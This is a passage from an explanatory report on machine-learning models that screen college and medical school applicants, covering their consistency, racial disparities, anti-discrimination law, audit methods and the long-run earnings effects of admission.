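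Deleting race raised the average inconsistency by 39%, probably because race had separated applicants strongly and removing it left more of them close to the cutoff. Inconsistency rose for Hispanic, Asian, white and multiracial applicants and for those who did not state their race, but not for Black applicants, whom the race-blind versions left out more consistently. There were too few Native American and Pacific Islander applicants to tell.

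Inconsistency alone does not put a group at a disadvantage. A lottery among equally strong applicants would be unpredictable for each of them but fair to every group. Inconsistency does undermine a college's claim that the people just inside the cutoff are better than those just outside. The method probably exaggerates the problem a little, because each random draw leaves out more than a third of the distinct files, all of which a college training one model would use. The researchers suggest averaging the predictions of many versions, which would make the ranking steadier but not fairer. The old rule of sorting by mathematics course and test score gives the same result every time and probably still penalizes URM applicants.

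### When the other applicants change

Because places are limited, an applicant might get in one year and not the next with an identical file. The predictions of a model trained on past decisions therefore partly reflect the competition in the year its training data came from, and averaging cannot fix this.

*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) describes this dependence with two measures. *Instability* is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies. Suppose a music department prefers equal numbers of violinists and cellists, but has run out of cellists and given the spare places to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department may admit the cellist and a violinist it had turned down, and drop two bassists, which changes the results of three existing applicants.

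*Variability* is the number of admitted applicants whom a single newcomer could push out, depending on who the newcomer is. Suppose a school has two places and gives one to the applicant with the best English score and the other to the remaining applicant with the best mathematics score. Ana has 90 in English and 60 in mathematics, Ben has 60 in English and 90 in mathematics, and both get in. A newcomer with 95 in English and 50 in mathematics would take Ana's place, while one with 50 in English and 95 in mathematics would take Ben's, so the variability is two. Admitting the top two applicants from a single ranking cannot reproduce this, because any newcomer who got in would push out the same person, the lower-ranked of the two.

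Dong and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A model that scores applicants one by one and admits everyone above a fixed score cannot reproduce the decisions of any school with a limited number of places. A model that ranks applicants and fills the places from the top can do so only where both measures equal one, meaning that the school itself works from a single ranked list.

Researchers tested how well models predict admission when the applicants change, using 199 New York City public high school programs whose published rules let anyone work out who would get in from any set of applicants. They trained a model for each program on the 2021 applicants, then gradually replaced them with 2022 applicants while keeping the rules the same. Accuracy barely fell for programs with a single ranked list. It fell further for programs that combine two or more lists, though six lists were little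 worse than three. The models also got worse at predicting results for the 2021 applicants they had trained on, because the newcomers had changed who got in.

This matters for ethnic groups because colleges that balance their classes are harder for a model to imitate. In New York, reserving seats under the city's diversity initiative doubled a program's variability, from one to two or from three to six. Variability is probably much higher at a selective college that balances majors, regions and backgrounds. Dong and colleagues report no results by ethnicity. Also, a filter that only has to place good applicants in a broad top pool needs less precision than one that predicts each decision.

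The field experiment offers slight evidence that some groups' scores are more sensitive to changes from year to year. Adding an older season to the training data raised URM applicants' average score by about half a decile and lowered other applicants' by less than a tenth. Lee, Alvero and colleagues attribute this to small changes in how the university had treated URM applicants from one season to the next. A college that retrains its model every summer may therefore move a whole group up or down the reading order without anyone deciding to.

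### Medical schools that choose interviewees by model

At some American medical schools, a model's score decides which applications the committee reads closely. The Zucker School of Medicine at Hofstra/Northwell, in New York, receives more than 5,000 applications a year, interviews 700 to 800 people and enrolls about 100. At 20 minutes per file, reading every file once takes about 1,665 hours.

Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, trained boosted decision trees on five years of one medical school's decisions about whom to interview. The data covered 22,258 usable applications with 20 features, including grades, MCAT scores, hours of research and volunteering, whether the applicant was Black, Latino or Native American, and whether they had a connection to the school, such as a relative on its staff. The model did not use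 essays or recommendation letters. On applications it had not seen, it matched the school's decision 88% of the time, with an AUC of 0.93. Based on the published error rates, rejecting everyone would have matched the school's decisions about 83% of the time.

The researchers then tested the model on 6,092 applications from 2020–21, in a simulation that ran alongside the real season. The model invited applicants with high scores, rejected those with low scores and left 1,689 uncertain cases to human reviewers. It invited 412 applicants, so it rejected about 3,990, or two-thirds of the total. The model and reviewers together matched the school's actual decisions 96% of the time.

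That figure makes the model look better than it is, because it includes the files that people decided. If those decisions count as correct, about 100 of the model's 412 invitations and about 150 of its rejections were wrong. The 150 wrongly rejected applicants were about 4% of the model's rejections, but about one in seven of all the applicants the school wanted to interview. Keir and colleagues consider the model better suited to rejecting than to inviting.

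The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Guide to Navigating AI Use Cases in Medical Education Selection* (2025) warns that models tend to predict "no" for nearly everyone when programs invite only 1% to 20% of applicants. It advises developers to penalize a missed invitation more heavily than a missed rejection during training.

Compared with the whole pool, the model rejected Black and Latino applicants less often. It invited Latino applicants at least as often as others, and Black applicants somewhat less often. Native American applicants did worse on both counts, but there were only 36 of them, and Keir and colleagues recommend that a person review every Native American application. They stress that these comparisons do not account for applicants' qualifications. They report no results for Asian American applicants. The model also used race as an input, and removing it would change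 the scores of the groups they checked.

The school now uses such a system on real applications. According to AAMCNews' *AI will now read your medical school application*, software screens about 5,000 applications a year and sorts them into "yes," "no" and "further review." Committee members then review the "yes" and "further review" files, about 1,500 to 2,000 a year. The committee doesn't normally read the files of the other 3,000 or more applicants in full, which is close to a hard cut. Admissions leaders stress that the software only makes recommendations and that staff check them, but the article does not say how closely anyone checks the "no" files. The software replaces a cruder practice at many medical schools, which have long used grades and test scores to send applications to what is in effect a "no" pile.

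The NYU Grossman School of Medicine uses a model in the same way. Marc Triola, the associate dean who oversaw the work, said on the Academic Medicine Podcast's *Do What You Do Better* that applications rose from about 6,500 a year to just under 10,000 after the school announced free tuition for every student. According to GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a list on a commercial admissions website, the model was trained on 14,555 applications from 2013 to 2017 to sort applicants into invite, hold and reject. Its AUC was about 0.83 for identifying invitations and rejections but only 0.62 to 0.64 for the uncertain middle group, which is not much better than guessing.

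NYU tested its model more thoroughly than most. It first ran the model for a season without showing the results to the faculty who were screening. In the 2019 season, it randomly assigned about 3,700 applicants to screening by faculty or by the model. Unlike the undergraduate experiment, this trial had a group that no model had scored. Triola said his team compared recommendations for underrepresented applicants and by gender, and was confident that the model had not added or amplified bias. He also said the model saves about 6,000 hours of faculty time a year, and that the admissions committee still decides whom to interview.

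According to GradPilot, Zucker and NYU are the only medical schools that both use a model and have published tests of it. Other schools are following. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Screening and Selection of Medical School Applicants* (Hoover, Greene and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference that October, describes a system at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system with its own medical school. George Washington University, which receives 13,000 applications a year, is developing a tool to cover the entire application, and the University of Cincinnati plans to start with essays.

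Zucker and NYU both judged their models mainly by how well the models reproduced earlier screeners' choices, a test that the program at St George's would have passed. AAMC cautions that past invitations may not reflect an applicant's potential, and recommends comparing interview decisions with how students later perform. But a school sees only how the students it admits perform, which is known as the selective labels problem. To learn how applicants its model would reject might perform, it has to interview and admit some of them anyway.

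## Anti-discrimination law and auditing

The Zucker and NYU medical schools tested their screening models voluntarily. No federal law requires an American college to test such a model for bias or tell applicants that it uses one. However, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" at colleges that take federal money, as nearly all do. Whether a filter breaks that law depends largely on whether discrimination must be intentional or can consist of unequal results alone.

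### Purpose and result

*Intentional discrimination* means treating a person differently because of race. It also covers a rule that doesn't mention race, if the people who adopted it wanted to help or harm a racial group. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of them men, the Supreme Court held that a rule is intentionally discriminatory only if officials chose it because of its effect on a group, and that knowing it would hurt the group is not enough.

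A rule has a *disparate impact* when it produces a much worse result for one group without mentioning that group, whatever the rule's purpose. A claim usually has three stages. The complainant shows the gap, typically by comparing selection rates. The college must then show that the rule meets a real educational need. If it does, the complainant can still win by pointing to another rule that would meet the need with a smaller gap. A filter that sorts by raw SAT score could fail at this last stage if a model that also counted grades and courses found equally good students with a smaller gap.

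| Filter | Intentional discrimination? | Disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads applicants' race | Yes | Rarely matters, since the use of race is enough |
| Reads proxies chosen to raise diversity | Disputed | Possible, if white or Asian applicants do much worse |
| Race-blind, with unequal results | No, unless the college chose it for those results | Yes, unless the college can justify it |

A college that includes applicants' race in its model's inputs intentionally treats them differently by race, even if it only wants to correct for recommendation letters that underrate Black students. After the 2023 ruling, a college may still collect race, withhold it from the model and use it afterward to compare results across groups.

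It is harder to say whether a race-blind model trained on old decisions discriminates intentionally, because it may reproduce a past racial preference through proxies that nobody chose for that purpose. A college that discovered this and kept the model because of it would be discriminating intentionally, but one that never checked probably would not be. No court appears to have ruled on such a model.

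### Federal agencies drop disparate impact

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal agencies' regulations had also prohibited criteria with a discriminatory effect, but the Court held that individuals could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI rules that December. The department argued that the rules prohibited conduct that Congress had allowed, and that a college facing liability for unequal results has a strong reason to balance its class by race, which the Constitution forbids. The Department of Education (2026) made the same change on July 24, 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS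 Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds many medical schools, did so too.

In its announcement, the Department of Education overstated the effect of the old provisions by saying they let demographic data alone prove a violation. A college could defend an unequal rule by showing that it needed the rule. Critics object that the change removes protection from students hurt by neutral rules. In the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), sixty organizations demanded that the department restore the provisions.

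An applicant from a group that does badly under a race-blind filter now has little chance of federal help without evidence that the college intended the result. State law may offer more help. In *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) note that state civil rights laws remain in force, and they expect a legal challenge to the Education Department's rule.

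Federal policy still gives colleges a reason to look at results by race. Pillsbury's *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the attorney general recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. A college that follows this advice may find a gap it has no federal duty to close, and it may create evidence against itself if it closes the gap by considering race.

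### The Davis Scale

The Justice Department's recent admissions cases mostly concern preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants. In May 2026 it found that the medical schools at UCLA and Yale had discriminated in this way. By late August its latest target was George Washington University (Higher Ed Dive, *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions*, 2026). In October the department accused Ohio State's medical school of favoring Black applicants over white and Asian ones (The College Fix, *Ohio State medical school discriminates based on race with ‘side door’ admissions*, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who recently left as head of the department's civil rights division, said that she had opened more than 100 investigations of universities and that staff were exploring AI to analyze the admissions data they receive (The Harvard Crimson, *Former DOJ Civil Rights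 Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use*, 2026).

The case most relevant to screening models concerns the medical school at the University of California, Davis, which scores each applicant's disadvantage using eight items from the application, such as family income, parents' education and whether they grew up in an area short of medical care. Staff consider this "Davis Scale" alongside grades and MCAT scores. The scale is a formula, not a learned model, but many screening models use similar features.

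The Department of Justice's *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026) called the scale a proxy for race. The department's strongest evidence concerns the school's purpose. The admissions dean had described the approach as class-based affirmative action and said that class had "a huge overlap with race". The school had also simulated how the scale would affect the make-up of an admitted class. The table shows the result of admitting the top 5% of a pool in which 22% of applicants came from underrepresented groups.

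| Ranking | Underrepresented groups | Average college grades | Average MCAT (old scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades and MCAT only | 10.7% | 3.88 | 38.3 |
| Adjusted for disadvantage | 15.3% | 3.87 | 37.8 |
| Double adjustment | 22.7% | 3.83 | 36 |

The school presented the scale as a race-blind method, and it does reach many people outside the underrepresented groups. About 22% of applicants from those groups had fee assistance, compared with 9% of others. Because the others were far more numerous, they still made up nearly 60% of applicants with fee assistance.

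The department's statistics are less convincing than its documents. In 2024, the school admitted 8.0% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 1.4% of white applicants, and the Black and Hispanic students it admitted had lower average grades and scores than the white students. A school that weighted poverty heavily and ignored race could produce the same pattern. The department also concluded that the school must have used race directly, because the Davis Scale alone could not produce the diversity the school wanted. The best test of that claim would compare applicants with the same grades, MCAT score and Davis Scale score.

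If the department's reading is right, a college would break the law by adding family income to its model to raise Black enrollment, but would be fairly safe using an identical model if it had added income because it helped predict graduation. An investigator would look for evidence of the motive in emails and slides. President Trump has also accused colleges of using personal statements to consider race, according to Fortune's *Highly qualified white, Asian and other students were denied admission* (2026), so a rubric that rewards essays about identity could attract the same charge.

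### Neutral rules before the Supreme Court

Courts have not settled whether a college may choose race-neutral criteria to increase diversity. In February 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to such a policy at a selective Virginia high school (Bhabha, Hartz and colleagues, 2024, *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County*). Two years later, a federal appeals court let a challenge proceed against Philadelphia's selective high schools for favoring applicants from certain zip codes. Ogletree Deakins' *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race* reports that the court found enough evidence for a jury or judge to conclude that the policy had a racial purpose.

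The Supreme Court has agreed to decide what such a challenger must prove. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) describes the dispute over admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. After the district began considering poverty at applicants' schools, the Asian American share of students fell. A parents' group sued, but lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still received a larger share of places than their share of applicants.

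The question in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) is whether a challenger must show that a group's share of the students selected is smaller than its share of applicants. If Asian American students are 30% of a college's applicants and a new filter cuts their share of the top pool from 45% to 35%, they have suffered no impact under the lower courts' test, because 35% is more than 30%. The parents who brought the case want other evidence of discrimination to count too, which could include the drop from 45% to 35%. The school board's brief is due on January 19, 2027, so colleges will choose most of next fall's class before the case is decided.

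### Federal data on who gets in

Until recently, the government's annual survey of colleges collected data on the race of enrolled students but not of applicants or admitted students, as the Department of Education noted when it announced a change in August 2025. Colleges must report all three in the new survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS). They must also break the figures down by grades, test scores, family income, parents' education and application round, according to the Association for Institutional Research's *ACTS Background*.

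In April 2026, in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Department of Education* (2026), Judge Dennis Saylor blocked the federal admissions survey for public universities in 17 states. Three weeks later, he extended the order to 178 colleges in seven associations. Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026) reports that he objected to the survey's "rushed and chaotic" introduction. These orders are preliminary, and colleges outside the case must still report. *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 600 college data staff about the first round of reporting.

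The Justice Department has also sued Harvard for data on individual applicants. A judge dismissed the suit on November 2, 2026, because the government had not shown that it completed the steps the law requires before suing. Quinn (2026), in *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed*, reports that the ruling did not decide whether Harvard discriminates or must eventually hand over the data, and that the department plans to refile.

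The ACTS figures could show that a college admits applicants with similar scores at different rates, but not whether a filter caused the difference. They record who applied and who got in, not which files staff read first, so they would look the same whether a model pushed one group down the reading order or a committee disliked that group's essays.

Congress may learn more about the filters from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on its behalf. In its September 2026 letter, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the office how, and how widely, colleges use AI to select students and award their own scholarships, how they check that the results are accurate and impartial, and how they deal with applicants' own use of AI. The committee did not ask specifically about race, but an answer on how colleges check their tools would show whether many of them compare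 results by group.

### Laws that name admissions systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that determine access or admission to education as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must test their data for bias, document how the system works and let people oversee it. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for a human decision, but not tools that profile individuals, so a model that scores applicants would normally be covered. It also lets developers process data on ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. They apply to systems used in the EU, so they would not cover Joan's university.

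Colorado's 2024 AI law covered decisions about enrollment in education. It would have required colleges and other users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on disclosure. Organizations must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they get an explanation and a chance to correct errors and ask for human review. An applicant may therefore learn that a filter affected her application, but the new law drops the duty that would have made the college look for gaps between groups.

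### How an audit works

An auditor needs each applicant's pool, race and final result. The college can keep race in a separate file that neither the model nor the readers see, though applicants who decline to state their race will be missing from it.

An audit usually starts by comparing selection rates. At Joan's university, the screening model put 12% of group A's applicants and 22.7% of group B's in the top pool, a ratio of 0.53. The *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from hiring that ACT's study borrowed, flags a selection method when one group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The model falls well below that threshold. To pass with a pool of the same size, it would need 506 people from group A, 146 more than it chose.

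The auditor then runs the same applicants through the previous method. At Joan's university, the old SAT sort had a ratio of only 0.38. Omitting that figure from the report would make the purchase look harmful, but reporting only the improvement would hide how badly group A still does.

The four-fifths rule can also flag a filter for harming the groups that people usually expect to benefit. In Lee and colleagues' 2023 study, the SAT sort had a ratio of 0.56, to the disadvantage of URM applicants. The race-blind model at the engineering-focused university had a ratio of about 0.76, but there the other applicants had the lower rate. A critic could use the rule to argue that this model favored URM applicants, even though deleting race had sharply cut their number in the pool. The ratio is close enough to the 0.8 threshold that rounding in the published shares could change the result.

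The four-fifths rule works poorly for small groups. If a college selects 20% of its largest group and six of its 40 Native American applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the rule flags the filter. With one more Native American applicant selected, the ratio is 0.875 and the filter passes. Auditors also calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap, and they can combine several years of data. The rule also doesn't account for qualifications, so careful auditors also compare false negative rates, using whatever stand-in for ability the college has.

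### Gaps that a pooled figure hides

An audit's result can depend on how the auditor groups the applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of one company's hiring software, which assessed 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. When the researchers pooled all the recommendations, they found no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. When they examined each posting separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the tool failed the rule for their group. Recommending both groups at the rate of the most-favored group would have advanced 40,000 more of their applications.

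These figures show that a company could truthfully report equal overall rates while its tool recommended far fewer Black applicants for some jobs. In the researchers' example, the tool may have favored Black applicants for warehouse work but not for finance, so the two patterns canceled out. The figures don't show that the rejected applicants were as well qualified as the successful ones.

A college's closest equivalent to a job posting is a program with its own places, such as engineering or the arts. In this hypothetical example, each program receives 1,000 applications.

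| | Group A in top pool | Group B in top pool | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Arts | 200 of 800 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Both programs | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 0.95 |

The college as a whole passes easily, but group A's engineering applicants are half as likely to be selected as group B's. Combining programs can also produce a gap that exists in none of them. If each group had 1,000 applicants, the filter would select 10% of those applying to engineering and 25% of those applying to the arts, regardless of group. With 800 of group A's applicants in engineering and 800 of group B's in the arts, the overall selection rates would be 13% for group A and 22% for group B. An auditor therefore needs both the overall and the per-program rates, and should also separate early from regular applicants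 and split broad categories such as "URM" and "Asian" where there are enough applicants.

The hiring study also found that one company's tool shut some people out everywhere they applied, because many employers used it. If a student applied to several colleges that used the same essay scorer and it underrated her style, her chances would fall at all of them. Models trained on each college's own decisions should give matching results less often, although they could still reproduce a prejudice that the colleges' committees shared.

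An auditor who finds a gap has to be careful about how the college closes it. If the college removes a feature because it doesn't predict success, it can defend that decision whatever the racial effect. A college could also train many equally accurate versions of its model and pick the one with the smallest gap, which disparate-impact law would once have encouraged. That model wouldn't use any applicant's race, but the college would have chosen it for its racial results. The Montgomery County case may decide how easily a rejected applicant could challenge that choice.

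## Long-run effects on economic mobility

None of the studies of screening models described so far followed applicants into their working lives, and it is too early for the recent ones to have done so. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) compared people who did and did not get into very selective colleges. Their chances of a very high income were almost the same at age 25, but the difference grew up to age 33. The field experiment with two models involved people who applied in 2021–22, so their earnings would not be very informative before the late 2030s. For now, a filter's effect on earnings has to be estimated from studies of people who gained or lost a college place for some other reason.

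### What a place at a selective college is worth

Graduates of selective colleges earn more than other graduates, but these colleges admit ambitious, well-prepared people who would probably have earned more anyway. In *Estimating the Effects of College Characteristics over the Career*, Dale and Krueger (2012) tried to separate the college's effect from the student's by comparing students who had applied to similar colleges, on the theory that people reveal their ambition by where they apply. They linked students who entered 27 mostly selective colleges in 1976 and 1989 to Social Security earnings records. Attending a college with an average SAT score 100 points higher was associated with about 6% higher earnings, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for where students had applied.

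Black and Hispanic students were an exception. Among those who entered in 1989, earnings in 2007 were about 7.6% higher for each 100 points, even after the adjustment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 16% after accounting for similar results among students at the same college. Attending a college 200 points higher also raised earnings by 5.2% for students whose parents averaged 12 years of schooling, but it made virtually no difference for the children of college graduates. Dale and Krueger suggest that educated families can help their children find good jobs whatever college they attend, while other students depend more on the college for contacts.

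Chetty and colleagues found that an average effect near zero can hide a large effect at the top of the income distribution. They linked admissions records from several colleges to tax returns and studied waitlisted applicants at Ivy-Plus colleges. These colleges put about 10% of applicants on the waitlist and later admitted about 3% of those, often to fill a gap such as an unrepresented region or a missing instrument in the orchestra. Applicants admitted from one college's waitlist were no more likely to get into other Ivy-Plus colleges than those it rejected, which suggests the two groups were about equally strong.

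Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raises the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. In their 2023 draft, whose figures differ slightly, the predicted chance rises from 10.4% to 15.0%, and the chance of working at a "prestigious" firm, one that hires many Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally well, rises from 8.0% to 24.5%. Average earnings barely changed, partly because the researchers measured them by rank and on a logarithmic scale, where a few enormous incomes count for little. Someone who loses a place at an Ivy-Plus college will therefore probably earn a similar salary but is less likely to become rich or influential.

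Students from rich and poor families gained similar amounts from an admission offer when their alternatives were the same. In practice, poorer students tend to have weaker alternatives, so they gain more from an offer. The study covers family income and does not examine the role of race in admissions.

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) found that legacy status, athletic recruitment and high ratings for activities and leadership help rich applicants get into highly selective private colleges. After controlling for the college attended, applicants with these advantages did no better after college than comparable applicants, and sometimes did worse. Test scores and academic ratings predicted success well. A model trained on these colleges' past decisions would therefore learn to reward qualities that have little to do with later careers.

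Ivy-Plus colleges enroll fewer than 1% of American students, so Chetty and colleagues caution that changing whom these colleges admit cannot raise economic mobility much. It could change who holds power, however, since a quarter of US senators and more than a tenth of Fortune 500 chief executives are Ivy-Plus graduates.

### Getting into a four-year college at all

The effect on average earnings is larger for applicants with weak records, who may not attend a four-year college at all if they are rejected. *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (Zimmerman, 2014) compares Florida students just above and just below a grade cutoff for admission. The cutoff was a 3.0 average at Florida International University, a large public college, according to the education news site Chalkbeat. Students with averages of 2.99 and 3.01 are much alike, so later differences between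 the two groups probably come from admission. Those just above the cutoff were much more likely to attend any university, and admission raised their earnings by 22% between 8 and 14 years after high school. Men and students who had received free school lunches gained the most.

A newer study of Texas admission cutoffs found effects in the same direction. NBER's *New Evidence on the Returns to Attending College* reports that Jack Mountjoy compared applicants just above and just below the test-score cutoffs at public universities there. Ten years after applying, about 53% of those above and 41% of those below had a bachelor's degree, and those above eventually earned more.

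Colleges that admit students at this level rarely need a machine-learning filter, but the Florida result is still relevant because it shows that a formula-driven admissions cutoff can cost applicants just below it a good deal of money.

### California after the ban

The closest evidence on what a stricter cutoff does to an ethnic group comes from the University of California. Before 1998, its Berkeley campus in effect used a first-pass filter, based on an index of up to 8,000 points calculated from each applicant's grades and SAT scores. In one example from its archives, Berkeley admitted underrepresented minority applicants who scored above 6,500 and other applicants who scored above 7,150. Staff read the files of applicants who scored somewhat below these cutoffs and rejected most of the rest by formula. Proposition 209, which voters passed in November 1996, ended the separate cutoffs by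 banning racial preferences at the state's public universities, starting with the class entering in 1998.

*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) links national college records and California wage data to everyone in the state who applied as a freshman from 1994 to 2002. It compares the change in underrepresented minority applicants' outcomes after the affirmative action ban with the change among white and Asian applicants from the same high schools with similar grades and test scores.

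| Outcome for URM applicants | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | −7.6 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree within six years | about −0.7 points, possibly chance |
| Same, quarter with the weakest records | −4.3 points |
| Earned a science or engineering degree | −1.0 point |
| Earned a graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average yearly wages, ages 24 to 34 | −5% |

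Many students who would have attended the most selective campuses went to the next most selective ones or to private universities, while those with weaker records mostly went to less selective public colleges. The 5% wage loss is an average over all underrepresented minority applicants, including many who would have attended the same college anyway, so the loss must have been considerably larger for those who lost a place.

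The whole wage loss came from Hispanic applicants. Black applicants lost at least as much access to selective campuses, but Bleemer found no fall in their wages, although there were fewer of them and the estimate is less precise. This seems to conflict with the gains Dale and Krueger found, but they combined Black and Hispanic students and couldn't show which group gained. A single figure for underrepresented minorities can therefore be misleading about earnings too.

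There is some reason to doubt the size of the wage effect. Using estimates of how much each college usually adds to its students' wages, Bleemer calculated that moving to less selective colleges should have cost URM applicants $400 to $900 a year in their early thirties, but their measured loss was about $2,400. He takes the difference to mean that these students had gained more than most from selective colleges. However, URM workers' wages were already falling relative to others' before the ban. When he corrected for this by comparing applicants with other college graduates of the same ethnicity, he still found a loss of similar size. This makes the finding more convincing but does not explain why the loss is so large.

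The students who took the places seem to have gained little. White and Asian applicants who just missed Berkeley's cutoff before the ban did about as well at other universities as those who just passed it, though the estimates don't rule out a modest gain from admission.

### Texas's top tenth

Black, Denning and Rothstein (2019), in *Winners and Losers?*, found a similar imbalance after Texas introduced its top-10% guarantee for public universities. Records from before the rule lacked class rank, so the researchers trained a random forest on later students and used it to estimate which earlier students would have been in the top tenth. They followed the high-ranked students the rule pulled in, from schools that had sent few people to the flagship campus in Austin, and the lower-ranked students it pushed out, from schools that had sent many.

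The students pulled in became more likely to attend college and to graduate, and there is some evidence that they earned more several years later. Some of them would not otherwise have gone to a public college in Texas, so part of their gain may come from attending college at all rather than a better one. About two-thirds of the students pushed out went to less selective four-year colleges and one-third to community colleges. Their graduation rates and wages did not fall. The published version, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023), reports the same pattern for enrollment and graduation.

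If both results hold elsewhere, a filter that wrongly rejects able applicants from poor high schools harms them more than it helps the applicants who replace them. Texas may be unusual, though. Chetty and colleagues compared students who were admitted to the same colleges but chose different ones. The choice made almost no difference among Texas's public colleges but a large difference elsewhere, so a displaced student in another state might have lost more.

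### The mismatch hypothesis

The *mismatch hypothesis* holds that students admitted to a selective college with weaker records than their classmates would do better at a less selective one. At the selective college, they might fail courses designed for better-prepared students, abandon a hard subject or leave without a degree. If the hypothesis is correct, a filter that rejected these students would benefit them.

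The best evidence for the hypothesis also comes from California. *Affirmative action and university fit* found that minority students' graduation rates rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and attributed 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to students attending colleges that suited them better. In this account, some campuses are better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less prepared ones, and a good fit matters most for students with the weakest records.

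Bleemer disputes this. The data behind that study recorded grades and test scores only in broad bands, so students who looked equally prepared before and after the ban might not have been. When he replaced the bands with exact values, the improvement disappeared. Graduation rates among enrolled students can also rise because a university has stopped admitting weaker applicants. His own figures avoid this problem because they cover everyone who applied, wherever they enrolled. If the mismatch hypothesis were right, the applicants with the weakest records should have gained most from the ban, but they lost the most degrees.

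Results from Texas and Florida also count against the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that less-prepared students do worse at more selective colleges. Students who attended UT Austin because of Texas's top-ten-percent rule graduated at about the same rate as the average student there, and Florida students who barely qualified for admission later earned more than those who barely missed it. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, the gain from being admitted off the waitlist was similar for applicants with higher and lower test scores, although all waitlisted applicants there are strong students.

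Researchers have not settled whether attending a more selective college makes students less likely to complete degrees in hard subjects. Students admitted because of the Texas rule were more likely to graduate but less likely to earn a science or engineering degree. In California, underrepresented minority applicants earned fewer such degrees after losing access to selective campuses, and their grades and persistence in introductory science courses did not change. Because these results conflict, neither justifies the claim that a filter steers students toward suitable subjects.

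### From a filter to a salary

These results allow a rough estimate of how much a change in a filter might harm a group. If a hypothetical college received 1,000 applications from group A, and a retrained model lowered the group's selection rate from 25% to 15%, 100 fewer of those applicants would reach the top pool.

The number who also lose an offer depends on how staff use the score. If staff see it beside each file, the field experiment suggests that a lower score cuts an applicant's chance of admission by about 0.42 percentage points, or 0.4 offers per 100 people. If staff read only the top pool, all 100 lose any chance of an offer. About 9% of the experiment's highest-scored applicants got in, so the loss would be about nine offers. That estimate is probably too high, because applicants near the cutoff are weaker than the average member of the pool.

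This calculation assumes that half of those offered a place would have accepted, and that each person who loses a place attends a college with an average SAT score 100 points lower. It also assumes that each would otherwise have earned $100,000 a year in their mid-thirties, close to the average for Black and Hispanic students in Dale and Krueger's younger group. At their estimate of 7.6% of earnings per 100 points, each person would lose about $7,000 a year.

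| Effect on group A | Score shown beside each file | Only the top pool read |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who lose a place in the top pool | 100 | 100 |
| Offers lost | 0.4 | 9 |
| Students who attend a less selective college as a result | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Earnings lost per year, all together | $1,500 | $32,000 |
| Earnings lost per year, per applicant | $1.50 | $32 |

Even in the second case, the group's average loss is tiny, because most applicants to a very selective college would not have got in anyway. The whole loss falls on four or five people, each of whom would lose about $210,000 over a 30-year career at this rate.

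The filter's effect on offers is the least certain step in the calculation. A college can measure the change in selection rates exactly by running both models on the same files. The interval around the earnings estimate is wide, from roughly nothing to about $15,000 a year, but several studies have measured the value of admission using different methods and large numbers of students. The estimate of lost offers varies more than twentyfold depending on whether the college reads every file or only the top pool. For colleges that read every file, it depends on one experiment at one university, which could not rule out an effect of zero. No experiment covers colleges that read only the top pool, and the figure of nine lost offers is an assumption.

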